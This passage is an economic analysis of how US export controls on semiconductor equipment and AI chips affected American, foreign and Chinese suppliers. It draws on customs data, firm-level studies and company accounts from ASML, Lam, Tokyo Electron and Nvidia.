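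The same thing may have happened in the chip data. Third-country equipment exports to South-East Asia rose after the controls, and most of South-East Asia is in Bonnet and colleagues' comparison group. When they added a separate term for the region, the estimated rise in sales to China went from 66 to 73 per cent.

The gap between restricted and unrestricted sellers also does not predict what a joint control would do. Minton and Mulligan show why with an example in which some producers in a market become more productive, as farmers might with better fertiliser. Those producers sell more, and their revenue grows relative to other producers'. If every producer improved, however, the price would fall for all of them, and if buyers did not want much more of the product, all of them would earn less. The comparison between producers shows how readily buyers switch from one to another. Similarly,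 a large gap between American and Japanese sales suggests that Chinese factories can switch easily, but it does not show how they would cope if neither country sold to them.

### What customs records leave out

A customs code usually covers both controlled and uncontrolled goods. If banned machines make up 30 per cent of American sales under one code and the ban stops all of them, a 43 per cent rise in sales of permitted machines would keep the total unchanged. A researcher using that total could therefore estimate no American loss even though the ban stopped every controlled sale. Whether a sale is allowed can also depend on details that no customs code captures. Hayakawa notes that the US government refused licences for goods that could support 5G telecom equipment but approved them for 4G.

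Customs records also leave out services. If an American company is barred from sending engineers to maintain machines in a Chinese factory, the lost service does not appear in goods trade data.

Exporting and importing countries often record the same shipment differently. Import values normally include freight and insurance, while export values do not. Importing countries also generally record where a machine was made, while exporting countries record its last known destination.

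Goods that pass through Hong Kong can be counted twice in import data. Suppose a $1 million American machine reaches Shenzhen through Hong Kong. American customs record one export to Hong Kong. Hong Kong records an import from the United States, and mainland customs record another, because the machine is American-made. Adding the import records gives $2 million unless one subtracts Hong Kong's re-exports. Hayakawa avoided this by using export records and treating Hong Kong as part of China. He found that combining the two caused little error, since over 90 per cent of Hong Kong's re-exports of American goods had gone to the mainland in recent years and only 2 or 3 per cent to Taiwan, the next largest destination. But his re-export figures stopped in 2022, so he could not tell whether those shares changed after the controls.

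A company's foreign plants cause a bigger problem for the diversion ratio. Applied Materials, a large American toolmaker, builds machines in both the United States and Singapore. If it moved production of 20 machines for China from the United States to Singapore, American exports would fall by 20 and Singapore's would rise by the same number. The ratio calculated by country would be 1, although the company had lost no sales and no foreign rival had gained any. Bonnet and colleagues estimate a 94 per cent rise in Singapore's equipment exports to China and describe the country as both a producer and a trading hub. Customs totals cannot show how many of those machines came from American companies.

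### A specification for a sound study

A study of chipmaking equipment should calculate the ratio separately for each type of machine and add a weight for quality:

D = Σ w_j (Y_j − C_j) ÷ (C_US − Y_US)

Here j indexes the non-American companies, w_j is the usefulness of company j's machine compared with the American one, and Y and C are actual and counterfactual sales over the whole period. The calculation should assign sales to the company that made the machine, wherever the plant is. The etching and deposition ratios should exclude lithography scanners, because no American machine does the same job.

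The hardest part is estimating what China would have bought without the controls. Chinese purchases of unrestricted machine types could show how fast demand was growing, as long as factories do not need those machines for the same production lines as the restricted ones. If they do, a ban would reduce demand for both. The researcher should also publish the ratio under different assumptions about demand, as in the example with three sellers, because customs data alone will probably not be enough to determine which assumption is right.

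Records of lost orders would be better evidence. *Win/Loss Data, Consumer Switching Costs* (Qiu, Sawada and Sheu, 2022), a paper for the US Justice Department, shows how to calculate the diversion ratio between two merging companies when customers face switching costs, as a factory does once it has tuned its production to one company's etchers. The calculation requires the companies' records of contracts won and lost, plus every company's market share in two periods. American toolmakers' sales records from before October 2022 would show which rivals usually won the Chinese orders the Americans lost, and those rivals are the most likely to have gained when the controls began.

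The period should start before the Huawei listing of May 2019, so that the baseline includes some ordinary years, and run at least to the end of 2025, with the same final month for every exporter. It should cover both the announcement and starting dates of the American, Japanese and Dutch rules. A separate ratio for each year would show whether replacement sales lasted or fell after the rush.

The natural quality weight for a replacement machine is the number of good wafers it produces per day for the chip the factory wanted to make, divided by the number for the American machine. Few people other than factory engineers know these numbers. Until someone gets them, results for weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 would show how much the displacement estimate depends on the weight. These results would not replace direct evidence on which chips Chinese factories can make.

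The ideal data are shipment records that list the maker, model, plant, buyer and order date of each machine. China's import records provide some of this detail by splitting the main equipment code into ten types. The Bureau of Industry and Security has the licence applications it refused, and the Japanese and Dutch governments have records of what their companies shipped. Matching the refused applications to the shipment records would show which refused American orders a foreign company later filled.

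## Studies that follow individual firms

Customs records, unlike published trade totals, name the company that imports each shipment, so researchers can see whether a factory that stopped buying an American machine bought a Japanese one instead. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, used China's records to study a 2007 US rule. After the rule, Chinese companies bought far fewer American goods and did not make up the difference with purchases from other countries.

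### The 2007 rule on goods with military uses

The rule took effect on 19 June 2007. It covered goods that American companies could otherwise sell to China without a licence, such as certain lasers, aircraft engines and navigation systems. Sellers now needed a licence if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use. Selling them for civilian use stayed legal. But exporters, especially smaller ones, often could not tell which Chinese customers had ties to the armed forces, and Liu and colleagues write that many avoided any sale that looked risky.

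Competitors in several countries faced no equivalent rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) acknowledges that some members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international export-control group, had said they would not adopt similar controls. Third-country suppliers were therefore largely free to take over the American sales.

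The bureau had published a draft in July 2006 and received 57 comments. Many commenters argued that China could easily get the goods elsewhere or already made them. The bureau then reviewed each entry for military usefulness, availability outside the United States and the size of American sales to China. Military usefulness counted most. The bureau removed entries that had limited military use, large American sales and many other sources, which cut the list from 47 entries to 31. It gave more weight to goods China could make itself than to goods it could buy from America's partners.

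The dropped goods gave Liu and colleagues a comparison group. In customs terms the draft covered 77 six-digit codes, of which the bureau kept 59 and dropped 18. The study compares firms that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with firms that had imported some of the 18 and none of the 59. It links the customs records to a government survey of larger manufacturers and to Chinese patent applications, for about 10,400 firms between 2000 and 2013. The main equation is

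y_fct = β × (Treat_f × Post_t) + θ_f + θ_ct + X_f × δ_t + ε_fct

Here y is an outcome, such as imports or patents, for firm f in county c and year t. Treat marks firms that had bought controlled goods, and Post marks the years from 2007 on. The model includes fixed effects for each firm (θ_f) and for each county in each year (θ_ct), and X_f × δ_t lets firms with different earlier growth, research spending and patents follow different paths. The coefficient β is the change in the outcome for exposed firms relative to comparison firms.

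### Purchases from America and from everyone else

Before the rule, 27 per cent of the firms imported controlled goods from the United States in an average year. After it, exposed firms were 18 percentage points less likely to do so than comparison firms, and the estimated value of these imports fell by 89.5 per cent. Imports of the same goods from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent. Imports from countries other than the United States fell by an estimated 7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from a 32 per cent fall to a 26 per cent rise.

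Many firms import nothing in a given year, so Liu and colleagues used the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that behaves like a logarithm for large values but accepts zero. The large percentages it produces do not measure lost dollars, because it gives great weight to firms that stop importing altogether. Suppose 27 of 100 firms each import $1 million of American goods and 15 of them stop. Dollar imports fall by 56 per cent, but the study's formula gives 89 per cent, or 68 per cent if the same imports are recorded in thousands of dollars. The American loss was clearly large, but the percentage fall in dollars could be well below the headline figure.

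The result for other suppliers also depends on the method. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with pairs of firms that were similar in size, growth and research before 2007. They also used synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the comparison firms and years so that they track the exposed firms more closely before the policy. The table shows the coefficients for import value as percentages.

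| Imports of controlled goods | From the US | From other countries | From all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | −89.5% | −7% (not significant) | −55.4% |
| Matched firms | −97% | −59% | −82% |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | −83% | +51% (not significant) | −12% (not significant) |

The American loss appears in every row. The fall in total imports disappears in the last row, which uses far fewer firms because it includes only those with complete records. That row's estimate for other countries is imprecise but consistent with a good deal of trade diversion.

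The way the study selects firms may also hide some diversion. Suppose 100 firms each have a one-in-five chance of importing a lathe in any year. Over seven years about 79 of them will import at least one, and about 25 per cent of those 79 will import in any one of those years. In later years only 20 per cent will, because the firms were not selected for buying in those years. The share importing therefore falls by five percentage points even without a policy. Comparison firms had by definition bought no controlled goods before 2007, so their imports of those goods could only rise. Both effects would lower the estimates for every source country, so a modest real gain by Japanese or German suppliers might appear as no change.

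In an appendix, Liu and colleagues compared products directly, which avoids most of this problem. All the estimates were negative, including those for countries other than the United States. But with only 77 products, few estimates were even weakly significant, and none of those for other countries alone were. The evidence still weighs against large-scale replacement by other foreign suppliers, but less strongly than the 55.4 per cent figure suggests.

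The bureau's review of the list also affects how far the result applies elsewhere. It removed some of the goods that China could most easily buy from other countries, so the goods that remained were probably harder to replace than those in the draft. A list drawn up without that review would probably have led to more diversion. The bureau gave more weight to military usefulness than to foreign availability, so the 59 codes still include goods that many countries make, such as ordinary lathes and ball bearings.

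They include no finished chips. Large jet engines are by far the largest item in the study's product table, and the other items range from laptops to X-ray tubes. The controlled goods include instruments for checking semiconductor wafers, but the dropped goods include optical instruments for inspecting wafers, so the goods closest to chipmaking equipment are on both sides of the comparison.

### Research and patents after 2007

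Liu and colleagues found that exposed firms responded by doing more research. Relative to comparison firms, their R&D spending rose by 49.1 per cent, their patent applications by 41.3 per cent and their number of active inventors by 30.4 per cent. Patent applications related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1 per cent and those in other fields by 41.6 per cent, so the firms did more than copy the missing imports. Applications that the patent office later granted also rose, which makes it unlikely that the firms were simply copying foreign patents.

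The R&D increase is no longer significant among matched firms, and the increase in total patents is no longer significant under the synthetic method. The increases in related patents and active inventors are significant under all three methods, though only weakly under the synthetic one.

The study also looked at Chinese companies that supplied the exposed firms with the controlled kinds of goods. Their related patent applications rose by 361 per cent from a very low base, from roughly two a year per hundred suppliers to about nine. Their R&D spending and other patents did not change significantly.

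Liu and colleagues identified these suppliers from tax invoices, which are available only from 2014. Their sample would include companies that developed a substitute for an American product after 2007 and won customers with it, but not those that tried and failed. Some of the increase may therefore come from choosing companies that had already succeeded.

A company can patent a design without being able to produce it reliably or cheaply, so more patents would not show that China could make the goods as well as the Americans did. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the patents led to lasting technological progress. Over the same period, the exposed firms' sales fell by 3.4 per cent relative to the comparison firms, and their capital fell by 5.7 per cent.

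### American companies that lost listed customers

Many later American controls named companies instead of goods. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) followed US companies whose Chinese customers were added to the US Entity List or one of two related lists. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York published the paper in April 2024 and a revision in February 2025, and the *Journal of Financial Economics* published a later version in January 2026.

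The researchers took customer and supplier relationships from a commercial database, which compiles them from company filings, press releases and news reports. They compared each affected supplier with other US exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, over the three years before and after a customer was listed.

Affected suppliers ended relationships with Chinese customers more often, including customers that were not listed. They dropped unlisted customers 50 to 75 per cent more often than comparable companies did, perhaps because they feared that these customers would resell the goods or be listed next. They also formed about 40 per cent fewer new relationships in China. The 2025 revision reports a decline of 60 to 68 per cent, but that figure appears to come from converting negative coefficients to percentages as if they were positive.

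The suppliers did not replace the customers they lost. Their total number of customers fell by about 13 per cent, and they gained no significant number of new ones in the United States, Europe or allied Asian countries within three years. Crosignani and colleagues also found no sign of the swaps possible in the two-supplier market described earlier, where an American toolmaker could take over a Korean customer that its Japanese rival had abandoned.

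The losses show up in the suppliers' finances:

- Share prices fell by an average of 2.5 per cent, relative to what market movements would predict, in the 20 trading days after a listing. The researchers put the total loss at $130 billion for 156 suppliers.
- Revenue fell by about 8 per cent and employment by about 7 per cent. Operating profit fell by about a quarter of its usual level, while capital spending did not change significantly.
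- Banks reduced their term loans to affected suppliers by almost half, charged them higher interest margins and lent for shorter periods.

The $130 billion figure is the least certain. It is the average loss per company multiplied by the number of companies, and price changes varied widely between listings. Even if the 250 events in the sample were independent, the average fall could plausibly be between about 1.2 and 3.8 per cent.

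Controls can also reduce companies' sales of goods that remain legal. In *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau study of the 2014 American restrictions on exports to Russia, affected companies also exported less of other products and sold less to other countries. Counting only the refused sales in the diversion ratio therefore understates what the restricted supplier lost.

CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, responding to Marco Macchiavelli, one of Crosignani's co-authors, argues that lost profits matter less than how American companies stand relative to foreign competitors. On this view, the main danger is that other suppliers take the sales and help China catch up. The study's evidence on the Chinese side is therefore more important for judging diversion.

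### Where the listed companies turned

Listed Chinese companies mostly replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones. Compared with unlisted companies, they ended relationships with American suppliers about 70 to 75 per cent more often and formed 50 to 60 per cent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly.

Based on the sample averages, a listed company with 15 suppliers might have five American and six Chinese ones. After the estimated changes, it would have about four American and eight or nine Chinese ones, which leaves no room for more suppliers from other countries.

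However, existing suppliers from other countries may have sold more. Crosignani and colleagues found that revenue at companies from allied economies, including Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the European Union, rose by 14 to 17 per cent after one of their Chinese customers was listed. The rise across all suppliers outside the United States was only 3 to 5 per cent and at best weakly significant. The researchers think allied companies gained more because their products are closer substitutes for American ones.

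The best evidence in the firm studies that third-country suppliers gained from the controls comes from data on each supplier's worldwide revenue, which do not show how much came from the listed customer. Toolmakers and chip companies in allied countries may have been growing for other reasons. The data on supplier relationships count a small contract and a billion-dollar one equally. They might also miss lawful sales to a listed customer that a company has stopped mentioning in public.

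### Whether listed companies did more research

Studies of the Entity List have reached different conclusions about how listing affects companies' research. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) cites several that found more patents or research spending after a listing. But *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, compared 182 listed companies with similar unlisted ones and found that the listed companies filed fewer patents and that their patents were of lower quality.

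The companies that had worked with American inventors before their listing accounted for the whole decline, which may explain part of the difference from the 2007 results. An ordinary manufacturer that loses access to an imported lathe can hire engineers to find an alternative, while a technology company that loses its American research partners loses some of its ability to do research. Another difference is that Liu and colleagues count utility models, a simpler type of patent, and Cao and colleagues exclude them.

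The two studies agree more closely about companies further up the supply chain. Cao and colleagues found a modest increase in patents in the fields that supply technology to the restricted ones, and Liu and colleagues found an increase among domestic suppliers.

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in research spending at listed companies between 2015 and 2022. According to the journal version, *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), companies under less strict licensing built larger inventories, and those under stricter licensing received more government financial support. Stockpiles and subsidies can both keep a company going for some time without new technology.

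Albertson and colleagues, at the research organisation MITRE, found that listing cut companies' revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and assets by 36 per cent, but did not significantly affect their solvency. The companies should not have shrunk so much if Chinese and third-country suppliers had fully replaced the American goods. However, some of the revenue may have been lost because foreign customers no longer wanted to deal with a listed company, rather than because inputs were short.

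### The 2007 result and the surge after 2022

Liu and colleagues found no gain for other foreign suppliers, while Bonnet and colleagues found that those suppliers' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by about two-thirds after the American controls. Both findings can be right, partly because the studies follow different buyers. Liu and colleagues include only firms that were already importing before 2007 and count small and large firms equally, whereas a few very large orders can dominate national totals. Suppose ten old factories lose access to American etchers and manage without them, while two new factories order 50 Japanese machines. A study of the old factories would find no switch to Japan, even though Japan's exports rose by 50 machines.

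Chinese demand also differed between 2007 and 2023. In 2023 China was building chip factories quickly, and buyers had reason to order before the Japanese and Dutch controls began. In 2007 some European governments had already said they would not follow the United States, so Chinese firms had little reason to stock up on European goods.

The type of goods also matters. The 2007 review removed some goods available from many foreign sources, while the customs codes for chipmaking equipment still include both lithography scanners and ordinary machines that American companies' rivals also make.

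Neither study shows American sales passing to another country's companies. In 2007 American sales fell, but other suppliers did not clearly gain. After 2022 other suppliers gained, but Bonnet and colleagues found no measurable fall in American equipment sales. The customs records used by Liu and colleagues name each importer but end in 2016, so they cannot show which factories bought the extra machines in 2023 or whether those factories had previously bought American ones.

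## What company accounts show

Customs offices credit a machine to the country that shipped it, while a company's accounts include all its sales, wherever it built the machines. Accounts are therefore a better guide to whether American toolmakers lost Chinese business to foreign rivals. American toolmakers' combined sales to China rose between 2022 and 2024. ASML's sales to China roughly tripled, but mostly through lithography machines, a market where American companies had almost no sales to lose.

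ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA sell 80 to 85 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment. All five gave sales records to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to the committee's October 2025 report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in the 2024 financial year, 66 per cent more than in 2022. That was 39 per cent of the companies' revenue and about a third of the $117 billion that SEMI counted as world equipment sales in 2024. The committee wants much wider export bans and chose which totals to publish, but the underlying figures come from the companies.

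### China's share of each company's sales

The table uses financial years, which end in March for Tokyo Electron, June for Lam and KLA, October for Applied and December for ASML.

| China's share of | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's equipment sales | about 15% | 29% | 41% | 33% | about 20% (forecast) |
| ASML's total sales | – | 26.3% | 36.1% | 29.1% | 19% (January to September) |
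| Lam's total sales | – | 26% | 42% | – | – |
| Tokyo Electron's total sales | – | – | about 45% | – | – |
| Applied, Lam and KLA's combined sales | – | – | about 39% | – | – |
| All five companies' combined sales | 25% | – | 39% | – | – |

ASML's two rows differ because total sales include servicing and upgrades, of which China buys relatively little. These brought in a quarter of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) mistakenly gives China's 33 per cent share of equipment sales in 2025 as its share of total sales, which ASML's *Strategic report* puts at 29.1 per cent. The Hindustan Times (2026) reports that China's share of equipment sales was about 15 per cent in 2022 and about 40 per cent in 2024, and that its share of revenue was 19 per cent in the first nine months of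 2026.

The other companies' shares have to be estimated. In fiscal 2024 one group of Chinese customers accounted for 25 per cent of Lam's worldwide revenue and 59 per cent of its Chinese revenue, so China supplied 25 ÷ 59, or 42 per cent, of the total. Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion to a similar group, which was 21.3 per cent of its Chinese sales, so its Chinese sales totalled about $5.8 billion. ASML's sales in mainland China were €10.2 billion, according to the South China Morning Post (2025), or $11.6 billion at the committee's exchange rate. That leaves about $20.6 billion of the $38 billion for the three American companies. These estimates rest on rounded percentages, and China's true share of Tokyo Electron's revenue could be anywhere from 40 to 52 per cent.

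### The surge at ASML

ASML's sales to China rose sharply in the middle of 2023. China's share of its equipment sales went from 8 per cent in the first quarter of that year to 46 per cent in the third, according to Caixin Global. Bonnet and colleagues found the same delayed jump in customs data.

Many of these machines had been ordered earlier. In its 2023 annual report, which TechPowerUp quotes, ASML explained that Chinese customers had received far fewer machines than they ordered in the previous two years because world demand exceeded supply. When other customers postponed deliveries in 2023, ASML filled the Chinese orders, which were for machines that make older generations of chips. Some of the toolmakers gave the House committee the same explanation.

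ASML's order book makes it plausible that some machines shipped to China after the American rules of October 2022 had been ordered before them. Customers worldwide ordered €56.9 billion of equipment in 2021 and 2022, while ASML sold only €29.1 billion, according to the results ASML (2025) presented in January 2025. A regression on shipment dates would count a machine that a Chinese factory ordered in 2021 and received in 2023 as a response to the rules, even though the order came first.

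Early buying probably explains some of the rest. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted ASML's three most advanced DUV immersion machines, which print finer patterns by passing the light through water. Chinese buyers replaced restricted machines with ones that ASML could still sell them. Their orders for two of the restricted models fell to zero in 2024, while their orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled. China's share of ASML's immersion machine sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024. Applied to ASML's unit sales, those shares come to about 56 machines in 2023 and 90 in 2024.

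### After the peak

China's share of ASML's sales fell after 2024, but ASML's sales to China in euros fell much less. If Chinese factories had only been buying early, those sales should have slumped once the factories had enough machines.

| ASML's total sales (€ billion) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To China | 7.2 | 10.2 | 9.5 | 8.4–9.0 |
| To everyone else | 20.3 | 18.1 | 23.2 | about 36 |

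The 2026 column is based on a Chinese share of 19 to 20 per cent of the €44 billion to €45 billion in sales that ASML expects for the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). On that basis, ASML's sales to China are 12 to 18 per cent below their peak but still higher than in 2023. China's share has fallen mostly because customers elsewhere have about doubled their purchases since 2024 as they build factories for AI chips and memory.

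The decline was also uneven. China's share of ASML's equipment sales fell from 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 27 per cent in the fourth. It was 27 per cent again in the second quarter of 2025 and then jumped to 42 per cent in the third, according to The Edge Singapore. ASML's chief executive expected China to make up a bit over 25 per cent of equipment sales in 2025, and the result was 33 per cent. In October 2025 ASML (2025) warned that Chinese sales would decline significantly in 2026, but the figures above imply a fall of only 5 to 12 per cent from 2025.

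The surge looks less temporary than it would if early buying were its only cause. Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that China's underlying demand was strong and would probably stay so in 2027 and beyond, as new factories open. ASML sells to these factories, however, and has an interest in calming investors. Chinese factories may also still be buying early, in which case the slump may not have arrived yet. By December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing the MATCH Act, which would restrict most of the DUV machines that ASML can still sell to China, so buyers had a new reason to hurry.

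ASML's limited capacity also complicates the test. The company expects demand to exceed what it can build in 2027 and 2028. If deliveries to China fall in those years, the cause could be a wait for machines, as in 2021 and 2022, rather than Chinese factories already having enough of them.

### Product by product

American companies could lose sales only in the kinds of machine that they make. The committee's descriptions of the five companies show where they meet:

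| Type of machine | American sellers | Foreign sellers among the five |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | none | ASML |
| Coating and developing the light-sensitive layer | none | Tokyo Electron |
| Etching, deposition and cleaning | Lam, Applied | Tokyo Electron |
| Measurement and inspection | KLA, Applied | Tokyo Electron, ASML (a small part of its business) |

ASML could hardly have replaced American suppliers' sales on a large scale. Its measurement and inspection machines, which compete with KLA's, brought in €646 million worldwide in 2024, 3 per cent of its equipment sales. Even if ASML had sold all of them to former KLA customers in China, they would have made up a small part of its €10.2 billion in sales there.

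ASML accounts for about half of the growth in the five companies' sales to China between 2022 and 2024. Its Chinese sales grew by about $8 billion, while the five companies' combined sales to China grew by about $15 billion. The ASML figure assumes that China bought 15 per cent of ASML's services in 2022, the same share as of its equipment, which would put ASML's Chinese sales that year at about $3.6 billion.

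The other four companies' Chinese sales rose 37 per cent, from about $19 billion to $26 billion. The American companies shared in that growth, since their $20.6 billion in 2024 was more than they and Tokyo Electron together had sold in China two years earlier.

Lam and Tokyo Electron are the closest rivals, because both make etching, deposition and cleaning machines. Lam's Chinese sales rose 44 per cent, from about $4.4 billion in fiscal 2023 to $6.3 billion in fiscal 2024. Some of that was recovery, since fiscal 2023 included the first nine months of the October 2022 controls. Between the same two financial years, Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted Chinese companies rose in dollars but fell from 24.6 to 21.3 per cent of its Chinese total, so that total must have grown by at least 15 per cent. The true increase could be much larger, so the figures do not show which company grew faster.

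Company accounts make it unlikely that American chip equipment makers lost a lot of Chinese sales to Japanese rivals, at least up to the middle of 2024, but a smaller loss might not show up. Companies usually break down their sales by region or by product but not by both at once, so a Chinese factory could have moved an etching order from Lam to Tokyo Electron while Lam's total sales in China kept rising.

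The five companies' sales outside China fell from about $69 billion in 2022 to about $60 billion in 2024. Customers outside China were cutting back in 2023, so a sale refused in China was harder to replace elsewhere that year than it would be in 2026. In 2022 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if China were shut out, chipmakers would build the factories somewhere else. That may hold over a decade.

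### Why customs data undercount American toolmakers

CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, citing the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, reports that American equipment exports to China fell only from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion in 2023. Lam alone had $6.3 billion in sales to China in fiscal 2024, and the three American companies' combined sales there were more than three times the recorded US exports for 2023.

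Servicing accounts for some of the gap, and the periods differ by up to a year. But much of the gap must be machines that American companies build in other countries, as Applied does in Singapore. The House committee says subsidiaries of American, Japanese and Dutch companies also make equipment in South Korea, Malaysia and Israel.

### Sales to restricted Chinese companies

The committee's best evidence of diversion concerns a narrower group of buyers, the Chinese companies it calls "restricted". A company is restricted if it, a parent or an affiliate is on the Entity List, on a Treasury list that bars Americans from investing in it, or on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Restricted companies can still buy some American goods, sometimes without a licence.

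In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold $786 million to companies that were restricted at the time of sale, 56 per cent less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold such companies $1.23 billion and ASML sold them $2.98 billion, together more than three times as much as in 2022. The committee concludes that American controls have put American toolmakers at a disadvantage, because foreign toolmakers can sell to customers that American companies must largely refuse.

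The diversion ratio for these customers depends on how much Tokyo Electron's sales to them grew. The American companies lost about $1 billion a year. ASML's gain was mostly in lithography, so rivals could have taken over at most roughly Tokyo Electron's entire $1.23 billion in sales, for a ratio of 1.2. If Tokyo Electron's sales tripled, as the two foreign companies' combined sales did, it gained about $0.8 billion and the ratio is 0.8.

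Both figures are probably too high, because the list of restricted companies grew. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest maker of NAND memory, joined it in December 2022. Suppose YMTC bought $200 million of machines a year from Tokyo Electron before and after that date. Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies would rise by $200 million, although its sales to YMTC had not changed. If YMTC had also bought $200 million of American machines in 2022 and then stopped, the comparison would leave out the American loss, because YMTC was not yet restricted when it made the purchases. The growing list therefore exaggerates the foreign gain and understates the American loss.

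To avoid this problem, the committee also counted sales to a fixed list of companies, all those restricted by February 2025, whenever the sale took place. In 2024 these companies accounted for 20 per cent of the worldwide revenue of two of the American toolmakers and 19 per cent of the combined revenue of ASML and Tokyo Electron. So these buyers, as a group, had not abandoned American suppliers by 2024.

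Lam's records suggest that American sales held up because new buyers replaced restricted ones. Between fiscal 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies restricted later rose by far more. The committee thinks that new factories were taking the place of the blocked ones. SwaySure and Pengxinxu, two chipmakers that the committee links to Huawei, bought from all five toolmakers before Washington listed them in December 2024.

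Companies on the Entity List could often still buy from American suppliers. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to sell to SMIC or its affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024, and the Bureau of Industry and Security approved 110 and refused 22. Most of the others were still pending or were returned without a decision. The bureau approved 39 of another toolmaker's 66 applications and refused 5. The committee thinks the approvals very likely excluded advanced machines. The approvals help to explain why researchers found no collapse in American sales after SMIC's listing.

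The December 2024 listings were a harder test because they covered customers that had become important to the American companies. In early figures for 2025, Tokyo Electron and ASML sold somewhat less to restricted companies than in 2024, though more than in 2022. This suggests they were not quickly taking over the blocked American orders, but the figures cover only a few months. In late 2026 Applied and Tokyo Electron each still earned more than 19 per cent of their revenue in China, according to the Hindustan Times.

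### Chinese toolmakers

Chinese toolmakers have gained market share more steadily than any foreign rival. The committee, drawing on research by CSIS and ITIF, puts their share of the Chinese equipment market at 6 per cent in 2020 and 14 per cent in 2023. The broker Bernstein, cited by the Hindustan Times, estimates that it rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The two estimates may define the market differently.

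A rise in domestic suppliers' share from 10 to 25 per cent cuts foreign suppliers' share from 90 to 75 per cent, a loss of one-sixth. Foreign companies' dollar sales still rose for most of this period because the market was growing so quickly.

The loss is uneven across toolmakers. Chinese companies do not yet sell a commercially viable DUV machine, though one backed by the state-owned toolmaker SiCarrier has reportedly built a prototype that SMIC is testing. Their gains are therefore mostly in the kinds of machine that Lam, Applied and Tokyo Electron sell. If lithography makes up a little over a fifth of Chinese spending and Chinese companies sell none of it, a quarter of the whole market is about a third of the market for other machines. Chinese rivals are probably a bigger threat to American toolmakers than Japanese rivals are, which fits Crosignani and colleagues' finding that listed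 companies mostly turned to Chinese suppliers.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to export controls. Chinese toolmakers were likely to gain share anyway. China set targets for domestic machines in 2015, long before the main American rules, and its largest chip investment fund has raised about $100 billion in three rounds, including about $48 billion in the round that began in 2024. But the controls also made customers unsure of their supply of foreign machines, which subsidies could not easily do. A chipmaker that has tuned its production line to Lam's etchers has little reason to try a Chinese one until it fears losing access to Lam's.

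The House committee argues that tighter controls would not speed up China's effort, because China already gives it the highest priority. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that losing access to ASML's machines would give Chinese companies much more motivation, although he thought a major Chinese competitor in lithography was still unlikely. Both can be right about different machines. Chinese companies already have working etching products, so an extra order helps them directly, while in lithography the obstacle is mostly technical, such as making precise enough lenses.

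### Nvidia and the Chinese market for AI chips

Third-country suppliers have had little opportunity to replace restricted AI chip sales. The main alternatives to Nvidia's processors outside China are also American, and the Taiwanese factories that make them fall under the foreign direct product rule. Nvidia's lost sales could be replaced by sales of its own weaker models or of Chinese-designed chips, or not replaced at all.

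At first the replacement sales went largely to Nvidia, which sold the downgraded A800 and H800 until the October 2023 update changed the performance limits. The Trump administration later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, case by case. By late 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 there and was telling investors to expect no Chinese revenue, according to the Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland. It still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in China in the three months to October, an annual rate of $9.6 billion, which is more than Lam's Chinese sales in fiscal 2024. Chinese companies have also used advanced chips in data centres abroad. The American company keeps those sales, but customs records show them in another country. A US rule of November 2026 began to restrict this practice.

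Huawei is the most important Chinese replacement, but estimates of its 2025 output of Ascend AI chips vary. The US government expected no more than 200,000. Press reports implied the equivalent of 250,000 of Huawei's best model, the 910C. One industry analysis estimated 800,000, made possible by a stockpile of high-bandwidth memory, and expected output to fall to about 300,000 in 2026 if memory stayed scarce. For comparison, the committee cites a forecast that American companies would produce and install over 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025.

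The 910C also does less than half as many calculations per second as the B100, the weakest of the Nvidia Blackwell chips in the committee's comparison. On that measure, 250,000 910Cs equal about 114,000 B100s. Huawei may have replaced much of what Nvidia was selling in China just before each ban. But if Chinese companies' demand without any controls would have been at all like that of American companies, Huawei could replace only a small part of it.

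Foreign toolmakers gained from this indirectly. SMIC makes Huawei's AI processors on ASML's DUV machines, and the committee says that Huawei's wider network of factories has used American, Dutch and Japanese equipment. A ban on an American chip can therefore increase sales of both foreign and American chipmaking machines.

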